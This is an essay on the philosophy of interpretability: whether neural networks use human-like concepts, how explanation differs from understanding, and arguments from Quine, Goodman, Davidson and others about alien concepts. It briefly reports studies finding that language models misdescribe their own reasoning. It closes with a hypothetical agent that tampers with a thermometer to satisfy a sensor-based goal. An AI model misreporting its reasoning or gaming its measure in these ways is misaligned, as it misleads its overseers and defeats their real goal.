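# Whether neural networks divide the world as people do, and whether people can understand their explanations

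## What a network learns, and how explaining differs from understanding

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might represent the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the output the odds that the photograph shows a cat. Or the input might represent the words of a sentence, and the output the odds for each word that could come next. The network computes its output using layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and its own constant (the bias), and passes the result to the next layer, often after replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a unit with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1 computes 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 and passes on 0.5. Few calculations in a network are harder than this, though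 a large network may do billions of them for a single answer.

Engineers usually start a network's weights at random and then run a training procedure. The computer feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network often generalises, meaning that it gives good answers on examples that played no part in its training. The engineers choose the data, the number of layers and the measure of error, but they do not pick the weights or write a rule for recognising cats. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built.

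To predict well, a network has to distinguish between its inputs. Training keeps whatever distinctions reduce the error, and these need not be the ones people make. This raises two separate questions about any trained network, which are whether it relies on distinctions that people also make and whether a person could follow a correct account of how it works. Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other.

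### Representations, features and concepts

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information about something in its input or in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests for representations from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The tests apply to a pattern of activity *h* and a property *Z*, such as whether a sentence is in French. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. The mutual information *I*(*h*; *Z*), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, must be high enough that a researcher can train a small second model, a probe, to tell from *h* alone whether the sentence is French. Second, the network must use that information, so that deleting it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. A researcher should be able to make the network treat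 an English sentence as French by copying in the activity from a French one.

Testing whether a network uses a pattern is important because correlations are easy to find. Some pattern in a translation network may well vary with the length of the sentence even though nothing later in the computation depends on it. A probe would still find information about sentence length in that pattern.

A feature is a single property that a network's internal activity tracks, whether or not people have a word for it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern that became strongly active at pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and at mentions of it in several languages, and that peaked only for that bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model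 brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. "Feature" can also mean the internal pattern itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend keeping the two meanings apart, as philosophers do when they distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. In this example, the content is the bridge and the vehicle is a particular mixture of activity across many neurons. Which properties a network tracks is therefore a separate question from where in the network it tracks them.

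A concept is a category that a person or a system uses to sort cases and draw inferences. Someone who has the concept of a bridge can recognize bridges, and also expects a bridge to have two ends and to be dangerous to stand on in a gale. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a network's features make enough of these connections to amount to a basic kind of conceptual understanding. They add that people will not be able to match every feature to one of their own concepts, because a network learns only the distinctions that improve its score.

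An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. A beginner at chess sees pieces and squares, while a strong player looking at the same board also sees pins and weak pawns. Ontologies often include latent variables, which are quantities that a model posits to explain its observations without observing them directly. For example, a teacher might explain a pupil's marks in algebra and geometry by positing a single "mathematical ability". A colleague might predict the marks about equally well by positing a separate ability for each subject, so the two teachers' ontologies would differ although their predictions barely would. Similarly, researchers who study neural networks can measure every neuron but have to posit the features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this with the way physicists came to posit subatomic particles.

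### Why a complete record is not enough

Researchers who study a neural network know the exact value of every weight, can repeat their experiments perfectly, and can change any number at any moment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist being able to see and move each atom at will. For any input *x*, researchers can print every multiplication and addition that the network *f* uses to compute its output *y*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this list the straightforward explanation, and point out that it is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. But such a list rarely helps people understand what the network is doing.

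A phenomenon called grokking shows what the list of operations leaves out. Some networks spend a long stretch of training apparently only memorising their examples, with poor results on anything new, and then abruptly improve on new cases, sometimes almost to perfection. Beckmann and Queloz report that the internal complexity of such a network tends to rise during the memorising and fall just as it begins to generalise. Suppose an engineer saves copies of one network before and after the change and gives both an example from the training data. Both answer correctly, and for each the engineer can print a complete and correct list of operations that proves its answer. One copy has memorised the case and the other has found a rule that covers it, but someone reading the two lists would have no obvious way to tell which was which. Running both copies on new inputs would show which one generalises,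 but it wouldn't explain why.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, which steps and representations it uses, and how a physical device carries out those steps. With full access to a network's weights, researchers can answer nearly every question at the level of the device. In mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by finding the causal steps inside it, they try to use that knowledge to work out the steps and representations.

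### Explanation and understanding

An explanation is an account of why something happens, and it can exist in writing or in code whether or not anyone understands it. The classic treatment of explanation in this sense is Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises, because the heat first expands the glass tube and then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. Hempel and Oppenheim divide such an account into a sentence describing what happened (the explanandum) and the sentences that account for it (the explanans), which state particular conditions and general laws. For an explanation to be sound, the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs, be testable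 by experiment or observation, and be true.

None of the four conditions mentions a reader, so an explanation could meet them all even if it ran to a million pages and nobody read it. The list of a network's operations comes fairly close to meeting them, since the output follows from the input, the weights and the rules of arithmetic. Those rules may not be laws of the kind Hempel and Oppenheim meant, given that their own cases rest on empirical regularities. But even if the list does meet the conditions, it explains only one output, not the network's success on new cases.

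Hempel deliberately left readers out of his account of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he worried that a bad explanation may give people a satisfying sense of having understood, and that this sense has no bearing on whether the explanation stands up to test. Michael Friedman replied that a psychological element does not make something merely subjective, since knowledge requires belief and few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) distinguish understanding from explanation on the grounds that understanding involves a thinking subject, whereas one can properly speak of a theory explaining a phenomenon.

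Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the view that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and then argues that grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Biologists often model a population as if its members mated at random. When animals mate with their neighbours instead, the model underestimates how fast chance alone changes the gene pool. Biologists correct for this by entering a number smaller than the real head count, called the "effective population". Strevens imagines a student who has learned by rote which formula for this number goes with which situation, and who gets the exercises right. She has a correct explanation, believes it, and by any ordinary standard knows it, since a competent teacher taught it to her. But she has no idea why the calculation uses a number other than the head count, and she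 is stuck when she meets a population that her formulas do not cover.

For Strevens, to grasp a property is to be able to recognise instances of it, and a person's grasp is better the more accurately she can do this and the wider the range of cases she can do it for. Other philosophers ask for more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and can anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. De Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, a criterion cited in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. He offers this as a sufficient condition, so a person who doesn't meet it may still understand in some other way. But on any of these views, someone who can find out what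 a network will do only by running it is in a poor position to claim understanding. The views share a practical test. Understanding is a person's grasp of an explanation, and she shows it by applying the explanation to new cases and by saying what would happen if things were different.

### What "a network's explanation" can mean

The phrase "a network's explanation" can mean the mechanism inside the network, a researcher's account of that mechanism, or something the network itself writes. Suppose a language model has learned to tell whether a number is divisible by nine, and its mechanism amounts to long division, carrying a remainder from digit to digit. A researcher who has studied only the model's answers proposes that it adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is divisible by nine. Her account predicts every answer correctly, because the two methods always agree, but it is wrong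 about how the model reaches them. It has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness but lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires the account's intermediate steps to match the network's activity layer by layer. An account of a mechanism is faithful only if it meets this second requirement.

Suppose someone asks the model about 4,554, and it writes that the number divides by nine because its digits add up to 18. This is false as a description of what happened inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that language models do not reliably describe the process behind their own outputs. But the sentence is still a good argument about 4,554, and would be just as good if the model had guessed. Similarly, when a network writes a mathematical proof and a computer checks it line by line, the proof's correctness does not depend on how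 the network found it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is right to call the mechanism an explanation. They adapt an argument that philosophers have long used to defend scientific theories, and say networks predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal patterns did not correspond, at least roughly, to real structure in the world. They also claim that each network has a single ideal account of its workings for researchers to discover. Williams and colleagues deny that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and the best description depends on their purpose. The argument from predictive success gives some reason to think that a successful network has detected something real, but it does not seem to settle this dispute, because several descriptions of that thing might all be correct.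 If Williams and colleagues are right, a network could look foreign at the level of single neurons and familiar at a coarser level, so anyone who claims that its ontology differs from ours ought to say at which level.

### Two ways to fail, and three reasons a reader gets lost

An account of a network can fail by being inaccurate or by being too hard to understand. The printed list of operations is accurate, but nobody understands the network by reading it. The digit-adding story about the long-division model is easy to follow but inaccurate. A person can understand that story and apply it to new numbers, but on Strevens's view she does not understand the model, because that takes a correct explanation. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle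 when their explanations are badly wrong. A reader's satisfaction with an account of a network is therefore no evidence that the account is accurate. To detect both kinds of failure, an experiment has to test the account by intervening inside the network and test the person's understanding by asking her about cases she has not seen.

A reader may fail to understand an accurate account simply because it is too long. Each step of the printed list is simple arithmetic, but no one could read the whole list in a lifetime. An account may also be badly presented. A table of coordinates for every street corner in Manhattan could hold all the information in a street map, but few people could find their way with it. Shortening an account does not always help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed computer file is smaller than the original but no easier to understand.

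The third difficulty is that the account may use a concept the reader lacks. If a colleague says she is late because of "traffic", her explanation would mean nothing to someone who didn't know about roads and rush hours. Only this difficulty bears directly on whether a network divides the world as people do. A proof can be too long for anyone to read even when every term in it is familiar, so its length is not evidence of unfamiliar concepts.

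In practice the difficulties are hard to separate, because a good concept shortens an account. Strevens's student has a list of formulas, each with its own conditions of use, while an expert has one general idea and can work out from it the formula for any population. Suppose a faithful account of a network, written in familiar terms, runs to a thousand pages. We can't tell from its length alone whether the network does a thousand different things or does one thing that has to be spelled out case by case because the reader has no concept for it.

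People can also acquire concepts they lack. Strevens describes beginners in physics who cannot see why a slope should push back on the block that slides down it. They draw the arrow for that force where the teacher told them to, but omit or misplace it in new diagrams until they understand the idea, and then they can draw it correctly in almost any diagram. A reader baffled by an unfamiliar concept in a network may likewise come to understand it. An alien concept would be different in kind, because it would matter to the network's computation but nobody could translate it into terms a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that networks contain few or no such concepts.

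## Philosophical arguments about concepts people could not translate

Philosophers argued about untranslatable concepts long before large neural networks existed. They mostly discussed speakers of unknown languages, animals and imagined aliens, but their arguments apply to networks insofar as they depend on what any learner can get from its evidence. Their conclusions differ a good deal in strength. The weakest is that a learner's concept is different from the ones people use. A stronger one is that the concept is untranslatable, meaning that no combination of existing human words expresses it. People learn such concepts fairly often, as physics students do with the magnetic field. The strongest, and the only one that makes the concept alien, is that it is ungraspable, meaning that nobody could acquire it even with years of teaching.

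### Quine's rabbit and rival theories

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist who arrives among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and nobody can point at one without pointing at the others. The linguist would like to ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. As the article *Quine Willard van Orman* explains, she must first decide how to translate the local words for "same", and a different decision turns her question into "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" The local man would give the same answer either way. The argument runs:

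1. A translator's only evidence is what people say and do in circumstances that anyone can observe.
2. Translations that give the speakers different ontologies can fit all of that evidence.
3. Therefore the evidence does not settle which ontology the speakers have.

Quine went further and held that no hidden fact settles it either. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) calls it striking that he reached such a radical view from such simple assumptions.

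Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares a neural network to Quine's linguist. An image classifier that has seen wolves only in snow may attach the label "wolf" to the snow. The comparison is loose, because a photograph of a wolf on grass would reveal the classifier's mistake, whereas no photograph could rule out any of Quine's rival translations.

Researchers who study a network also have an advantage over the linguist, because they can intervene inside it. If a network that follows animals through a video kept a separate internal marker for each individual, deleting one marker should make it lose track of one rabbit, and that would favour "same rabbit" over "another rabbit stage". Quine had a more general argument that internal access does not answer. If we pair each rabbit with the whole universe minus that rabbit, and reinterpret "hops" as "is the universe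 minus something that hops", every sentence stays true or false as before, so no experiment could separate the two readings. But this difference is harmless, because anyone who knows the pairing can convert one reading into the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine never denied that people can translate successfully. He judged a translation by whether conversation goes smoothly, and claimed that more than one translation might pass that test. A network's alien concept would have no adequate translation, so it is not the case Quine describes. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, adds that the indeterminacy of translation comes in degrees, and thinks the degree is probably not very high.

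Quine's discussion of rival theories seems to offer more support to someone who expects networks to think differently from people. If two theories imply exactly the same observations, no possible evidence could decide between them, so two perfect predictors might use different ontologies. Some examples of this are trivial. Respelling "electron" throughout physics, or translating physics into German, produces different sentences with the same consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the interesting version requires two complete theories of the world that nobody could convert into each other by reinterpreting their terms. That version would support untranslatable concepts, but Quine did not assert it, and called it "an open question" whether our own theory has such a rival.

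Real networks can differ under less exotic conditions, because their training data fall far short of all possible evidence. Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that when a network has more adjustable numbers than training examples, infinitely many models can fit the examples perfectly and still predict badly elsewhere.

### Goodman's grue

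Nelson Goodman gave the best-known demonstration that finite evidence does not settle which concepts to use, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He made up the word "grue", whose definition includes a date, here 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. A jeweller examines three emeralds before that date and expects to examine a fourth after it.

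| Emerald | First examined | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024, green | fits | fits |
| B | 2025, green | fits | fits |
| C | 2026, green | fits | fits |
| D | 2 January 2030 | predicts green | predicts blue |

Both hypotheses fit every emerald examined so far, but they imply different colors for emerald D. Examining another thousand green emeralds in 2029 would not help us choose between them, since each would also be grue.

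The natural complaint is that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's answer was to define a companion word, "bleen", for things that someone examines before 2030 and that are blue, or that nobody examines before 2030 and that are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before 2030 and bleen". To her, "green" is the word with a date in it. The argument can then go as follows:

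1. Any finite set of observations fits both familiar hypotheses and grue-like ones.
2. Logic does not favour either vocabulary, since each can define the other.
3. So a learner that makes predictions must prefer some concepts for reasons that do not come from its observations.
4. Therefore two learners can agree on every case so far and disagree on new ones.

This seems right, but it shows only that learners need a preference, not that networks' preferences differ from ours. Engineers call such a preference an inductive bias, and a network's comes from its architecture and training procedure. Goodman thought people prefer "green" because they have long used it in predictions. A language model might pick up that habit from human writing, in which "green" is common and "grue" hardly occurs. A network trained only on particle collisions has no human writing to learn it from.

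Grue is also easy to understand, although it differs from our concepts. Anyone who can read its definition can sort emeralds by it, so the concept can be translated.

### Ticks, lions and bats

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll thought that different animals inhabit different worlds, which he called *Umwelten*, even when they share a meadow. His main example in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) was the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, a substance given off by the skin of mammals. It then drops, and if it lands on something warm, it looks for a bare patch and bites. In effect, it has one category for deer, dogs and people. Uexküll argued that an animal sorts things by what its senses can detect and what its way of life requires, and that because species differ in both, they sort things differently. But he explained the tick's category in ordinary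 German, so a very foreign way of sorting the world can still be easy to describe.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is more pessimistic: "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He did not spell out an argument, but on a common reading, words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, and a lion's activities are too unlike ours for us to understand its words. It is doubtful that they are so different, since lions also hunt, sleep and raise their young. A human example from Freiesleben might support the pessimistic view better. People who lived 100,000 years ago probably had rich ideas about hunting that nobody now understands. Yet someone who could join them on a hunt would presumably begin to learn those ideas.

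Demichelis draws a different lesson from Wittgenstein. No rule fully determines how to apply a word, because applying the rule would require a further rule. Engineers train networks on examples instead of giving them rules, so he thinks it makes no sense to look for the rule behind a network's answer. That conclusion does not follow, because a network may learn a rule that nobody gave it, as apparently happens in grokking.

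Thomas Nagel, in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), argued that there are facts human concepts cannot capture. Bats find their way by echolocation, and a person cannot learn from her own experience what that is like for the bat. Nagel may well be right, but his argument concerns conscious experience, and a network could have unfamiliar categories without having any experience. Colin McGinn's argument in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) is broader. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property.

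1. Every animal we know of is closed to some properties. No training will teach a rat what an electron is.
2. Human minds are also the product of finite, evolved brains.
3. So there are probably properties to which humans are closed.

If the conclusion is right, ungraspable concepts are possible, but nobody can give an example, because explaining it would show that people can grasp it. The inference from rats to people may also fail if language, writing and mathematics have given people a different kind of capacity rather than more of the same one. Even if people cannot grasp some properties, it does not follow that any network tracks them. A network might succeed at its task using only properties that people could learn.

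### Davidson on recognising another scheme

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that talk of wholly foreign systems of concepts makes no sense. He starts by identifying a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so two schemes differ only if translation between them fails. Failure is complete if no significant range of sentences will translate and partial if some range will and some will not. His case against complete failure is roughly this:

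1. To treat a creature's activity as speech, an observer must credit the creature with detailed beliefs and intentions.
2. An observer could not credit it with attitudes that detailed without translating some of what it says.
3. So any evidence that an activity is completely untranslatable is also evidence that it is not speech.
4. Therefore nobody could have good grounds for recognising a completely untranslatable scheme.

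Davidson considers whether a chain of translations could get around this. Perhaps English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us he was translating Plutonian, we would have reason to wonder whether we had translated him correctly.

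Davidson admits the argument is incomplete. He thinks translating people's words is very closely linked to describing their attitudes, but says that until philosophers can explain the link better, the case against untranslatable languages "remains obscure". Later in the essay he adds a second argument. According to *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011), it is that a scheme that fits the evidence would have to be true, and we cannot make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable.

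A more serious objection is that something might exist even if people could not recognise it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* reports Davidson as claiming that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argued for the objection by imagining people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine and so could not understand Maxwell's equations. If everyone on Earth were like that, a philosopher among them who argued as Davidson does would wrongly conclude that concepts beyond their understanding were impossible.

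Networks also weaken the first premise. Davidson assumes that evidence for concepts has to come from interpreting speech. A network that predicts protein shapes does not speak, yet researchers can show that an internal pattern matters by deleting it and seeing the predictions get worse. They can do this before they know what the pattern tracks. Davidson might deny that such a pattern is a concept, but it would be just as hard to interpret.

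Davidson needs a separate argument against partial failure of translation, because the argument about recognition does not rule it out. When most of a language translates well, a translator has ample reason to treat it as a language, even if she cannot translate some of its sentences. Davidson says that a translator has to work out what people believe and what their words mean at the same time, which she can do only by assuming that they are right about most things. In his example, a ketch sails past and a companion with good eyesight calls it a "yawl". The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson thinks that no general principle decides whether the difference is one of belief or of concept.

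Commentators therefore list Davidson as rejecting partial failure of translation too. But he rejects the idea that a leftover disagreement could establish a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. He gives no method for translating what is left over, and no reason to think that nothing will ever be left over. His argument would not help a researcher who could interpret nine-tenths of a network's features to interpret the rest.

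### Natural kinds and universal explainers

Other arguments give positive reasons to expect agreement. A natural kind is a grouping that exists regardless of human goals, and the chemical elements are the usual example. All gold atoms have 79 protons, and samples of gold share a density, a melting point and a resistance to rust. Someone who sorts metals by colour will put gold with brass and make bad predictions about both.

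1. In some domains, things that share one important property reliably share many others.
2. A category that follows such a cluster supports more correct predictions than one that cuts across it.
3. Training keeps the distinctions that improve prediction.
4. So different learners in those domains will tend to arrive at the same categories.

This offers a partial reply to Goodman, and Quine made a version of it. In *Natural Kinds* (1969) he suggested that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection shaped it, since animals that kept generalising wrongly tended not to survive. Freiesleben observes that networks could test whether this sense has to be innate. If a network with no evolutionary history develops the same categories as people, perhaps categories come from solving hard prediction problems.

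The argument depends on how strong the clusters are. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), considers several kinds of concept separately. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, the features people use may already be the best ones for the task, so further progress need not make its concept of a dog any stranger. But people keep replacing their concepts in fundamental physics, and a more capable system might continue after people had stopped. Other concepts, such as that of a pawn, exist only because they serve someone's purpose. A system with other purposes would have no reason to learn about pawns and might invent concepts that people have no use for.

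If present human concepts miss the natural kinds in some subject, networks that find those kinds would share concepts that differ from ours. Freiesleben allows that many human categories may be social conventions, in which case there is no particular reason to expect a good predictor of nature to share them. John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is the more ambitious claim that a wide range of learners will converge on the same abstractions. It has a mathematical counterpart in the theory of natural latents.

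The physicist David Deutsch takes a different approach in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He does not claim that learners will agree, only that people can understand whatever any other mind understands. He calls people "universal explainers", and his argument leans on the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
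2. Any mind that creates and understands explanations is carrying out some computation.
3. Human minds have this universality, and people can make up for their slowness and poor memory with paper and machines.
4. So no explanation is beyond people in principle if some other mind can understand it.

If Deutsch is right, McGinn's comparison with rats fails, because people, unlike rats, are universal explainers. Deutsch thinks that believing in things forever beyond human explanation is much like believing in the supernatural. He can also point out that physicists learned quantum mechanics even though nothing in human evolution required it.

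The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which treats following a computation and understanding it as the same ability. A clerk with a pencil and unlimited time could work through every operation in a network and still not understand why the network works. Universality in Turing's sense guarantees only that she can follow the steps. Deutsch would reply that understanding is also a computation, so a person could in principle run it. But a clerk who carried out, step by step, the computation of a mind that understood the network would not obviously come to understand the network herself. Even if people could in principle understand an explanation that took ten thousand years to follow, as Deutsch's view implies, it would be useless to anyone alive.

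### Human and non-human concepts in networks

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply this debate to networks in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They define alien content as content that human beings do not or cannot express, and think it highly plausible that sophisticated systems have some. A central example is AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. They argue that a state's meaning depends on how the system came to have it, and that networks and people come to have their states in very different ways. The definition covers both concepts that people happen not to use and concepts that they could never use, and a difference in history supports the first possibility much better than the second. The same premise counts against alien content in a language model, which learns its words from human writing and so has a connection to ordinary meanings that AlphaGo lacks.

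Freiesleben relies on experiments instead. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively. By this standard, the set of human concepts keeps growing, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago. A network's concept also becomes human as soon as one researcher masters it and can talk about it.

He finds evidence on both sides. Engineers routinely take parts of a network trained for one task and reuse them in another, which would not work if the network had learned only quirks of its first set of data. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) look for human concepts in networks. They collect images that contain a concept and images that do not, find the direction in the network's activity that separates them, and check whether moving along it changes the network's answer. They found, for example, that one classifier relied on colours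 such as red to recognise fire engines. But researchers cannot use this method to discover a concept they lack, because they have to supply the examples.

Freiesleben doubts that single units in a network stand for single concepts. Like Harding, he requires that a part of a network both respond to a concept and affect what the network does with it. One well-known project compared the image regions that activated a unit with the regions that people had labelled. It counted a match when the shared area was as little as 4 per cent of the two regions combined, and even the best examples it displayed reached only about 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units usually reduced performance on a class by around 8 per cent, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. The label on a single unit is poor evidence that a network has a concept of an aeroplane,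 though the network may still have one spread across many units.

The evidence for non-human concepts comes mainly from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images but that people do not use. Freiesleben gives the example of the fine texture typical of sweaters. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do. He leaves open whether people could come to understand the non-human concepts.

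### Artefacts and proxies

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Cameron Buckner argues that a pattern people cannot make sense of can be an artefact, meaning something produced by the network's way of processing data, and still carry real predictive information. For example, a siren sounds higher as an ambulance approaches because the ambulance is moving relative to the listener, although the siren itself has not changed. Someone who knows this can use the change in pitch to work out the ambulance's speed. Similarly, a pattern might exist only relative to a certain kind of network and still be a reliable guide to something. To use it safely, people would need a theory of how it arises, but they would not need to see the pattern for themselves.

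Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts in the full sense. On his account, a concept is a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise, combine with others and enrich by connecting it to new ones. A proxy is a stand-in that works only in certain settings, like a colleague who may vote on your behalf at a meeting but cannot do the rest of your job. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept across one set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set.

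Boge's clearest cases come from physics. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to spot a hypothetical particle in simulated collision data. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished collisions that contained it from those that did not. In one simulation, this reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network was reduced to guessing only after they also removed information about the directions in which electrons and positrons scattered. The researchers had not given the network these quantities directly, so it had evidently extracted equivalent information from the data. Boge still denies that the network had the concept of mass, because it presumably had nothing corresponding to "particle" or "decay" to connect with that concept.

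In another experiment, Iten and colleagues (2020) trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a pendulum from data compressed into three internal units. One unit tracked how strongly friction damped the swing, another tracked the spring constant in the equation of motion, and the third stayed almost inactive. This fits the argument from natural kinds, since the network recovered the two quantities that physicists use. But Boge notes that the researchers could interpret the units so easily because they already knew which quantities to plot them against. If the units had tracked something physics had no name for, the researchers would have learned very little from the same plots.

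This leads to what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for cues from his trainer, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on accidental cues. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found something real and general that nobody has the concepts to recognise. Scientists would then have accurate predictions without the understanding that usually comes with them.

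Boge resists calling these proxies alien concepts, because tiny changes to an image can make a network get the answer wrong. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man who had put on a little make-up, Boge says, we would doubt the officer's faculties before we credited him with alien concepts. This is a fair objection to calling every strange response a concept, but it is weaker against a pattern that predicts correctly across a wide range of ordinary cases, since a pattern can be informative even if deliberate tampering defeats it. Boge agrees that proxies are enough to create his problem, and thinks they even make it worse, because a system with real concepts could probably teach them to us. He also expected that later systems, trained on several kinds of input, might have a better claim to concepts.

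### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to define alien concepts. Let *C*<sub>M</sub> be the concepts that a machine can use and *C*<sub>H</sub> the concepts that its human interpreter understands. If every member of *C*<sub>M</sub> is also in *C*<sub>H</sub>, the interpreter can understand all the machine's concepts immediately. Otherwise, the remainder, *C*<sub>M</sub> \ *C*<sub>H</sub>, contains the machine's concepts that the interpreter does not yet have. The alien concepts, *C*<sub>A</sub>, are those in this remainder that matter to the machine's computation and that people cannot come to understand through any effort, translation or explanation.

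For example, a network might use the concepts of a wheel, snow, a certain texture and some fourth thing. Its interpreter already has the concepts of a wheel and snow, so the remainder is the texture and the fourth thing. The texture isn't alien if she can learn to recognise and reason about it in an afternoon. The fourth thing is alien only if no amount of teaching would enable her to do the same. Grue, the tick's category and the sweater texture are evidence that a remainder can exist, but not that it contains anything alien.

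The strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought. The principle is closely related to Deutsch's universality, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not take universality as established. They have not defined the complexity class, and they leave it to others to decide how to measure "most" of a system's behaviour, though they mention the share of variance explained as one option.

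Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments that the principle is true. It is a conjecture, and they defend only the claim that interpretability depends on it. It is hard to see how researchers could explain a network to anyone if most of its important concepts were alien, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against the weak principle should make them reconsider what they work on. Narrower aims may depend less on the principle. An engineer who wants to know only whether a network uses a patient's sex in a diagnosis could find out even if the network had a hundred alien concepts unrelated to sex.

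The conjecture is also difficult to test. If researchers cannot explain a pattern that clearly matters to a network, the concept may be alien, but it may also be a familiar one in an unhelpful form, or one that a better teacher could get across. Successes do not settle the question either, because researchers will explain the easiest concepts first. In a more informative test, researchers would choose patterns by how much they matter to the network's performance, before anyone knew whether they were interpretable, and then measure how many of them people could learn to use on new cases.

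## Mathematical conditions for translating between two models of the world

An agent that pursues a goal needs a description of it in the terms of some ontology. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what should happen to the goal if the agent adopts a better ontology. Suppose programmers give an agent a classical model of physics and tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without atoms, its instructions no longer refer to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which both models share. But they want a warm room, and an agent whose only goal was a certain reading might tamper with the thermometer.

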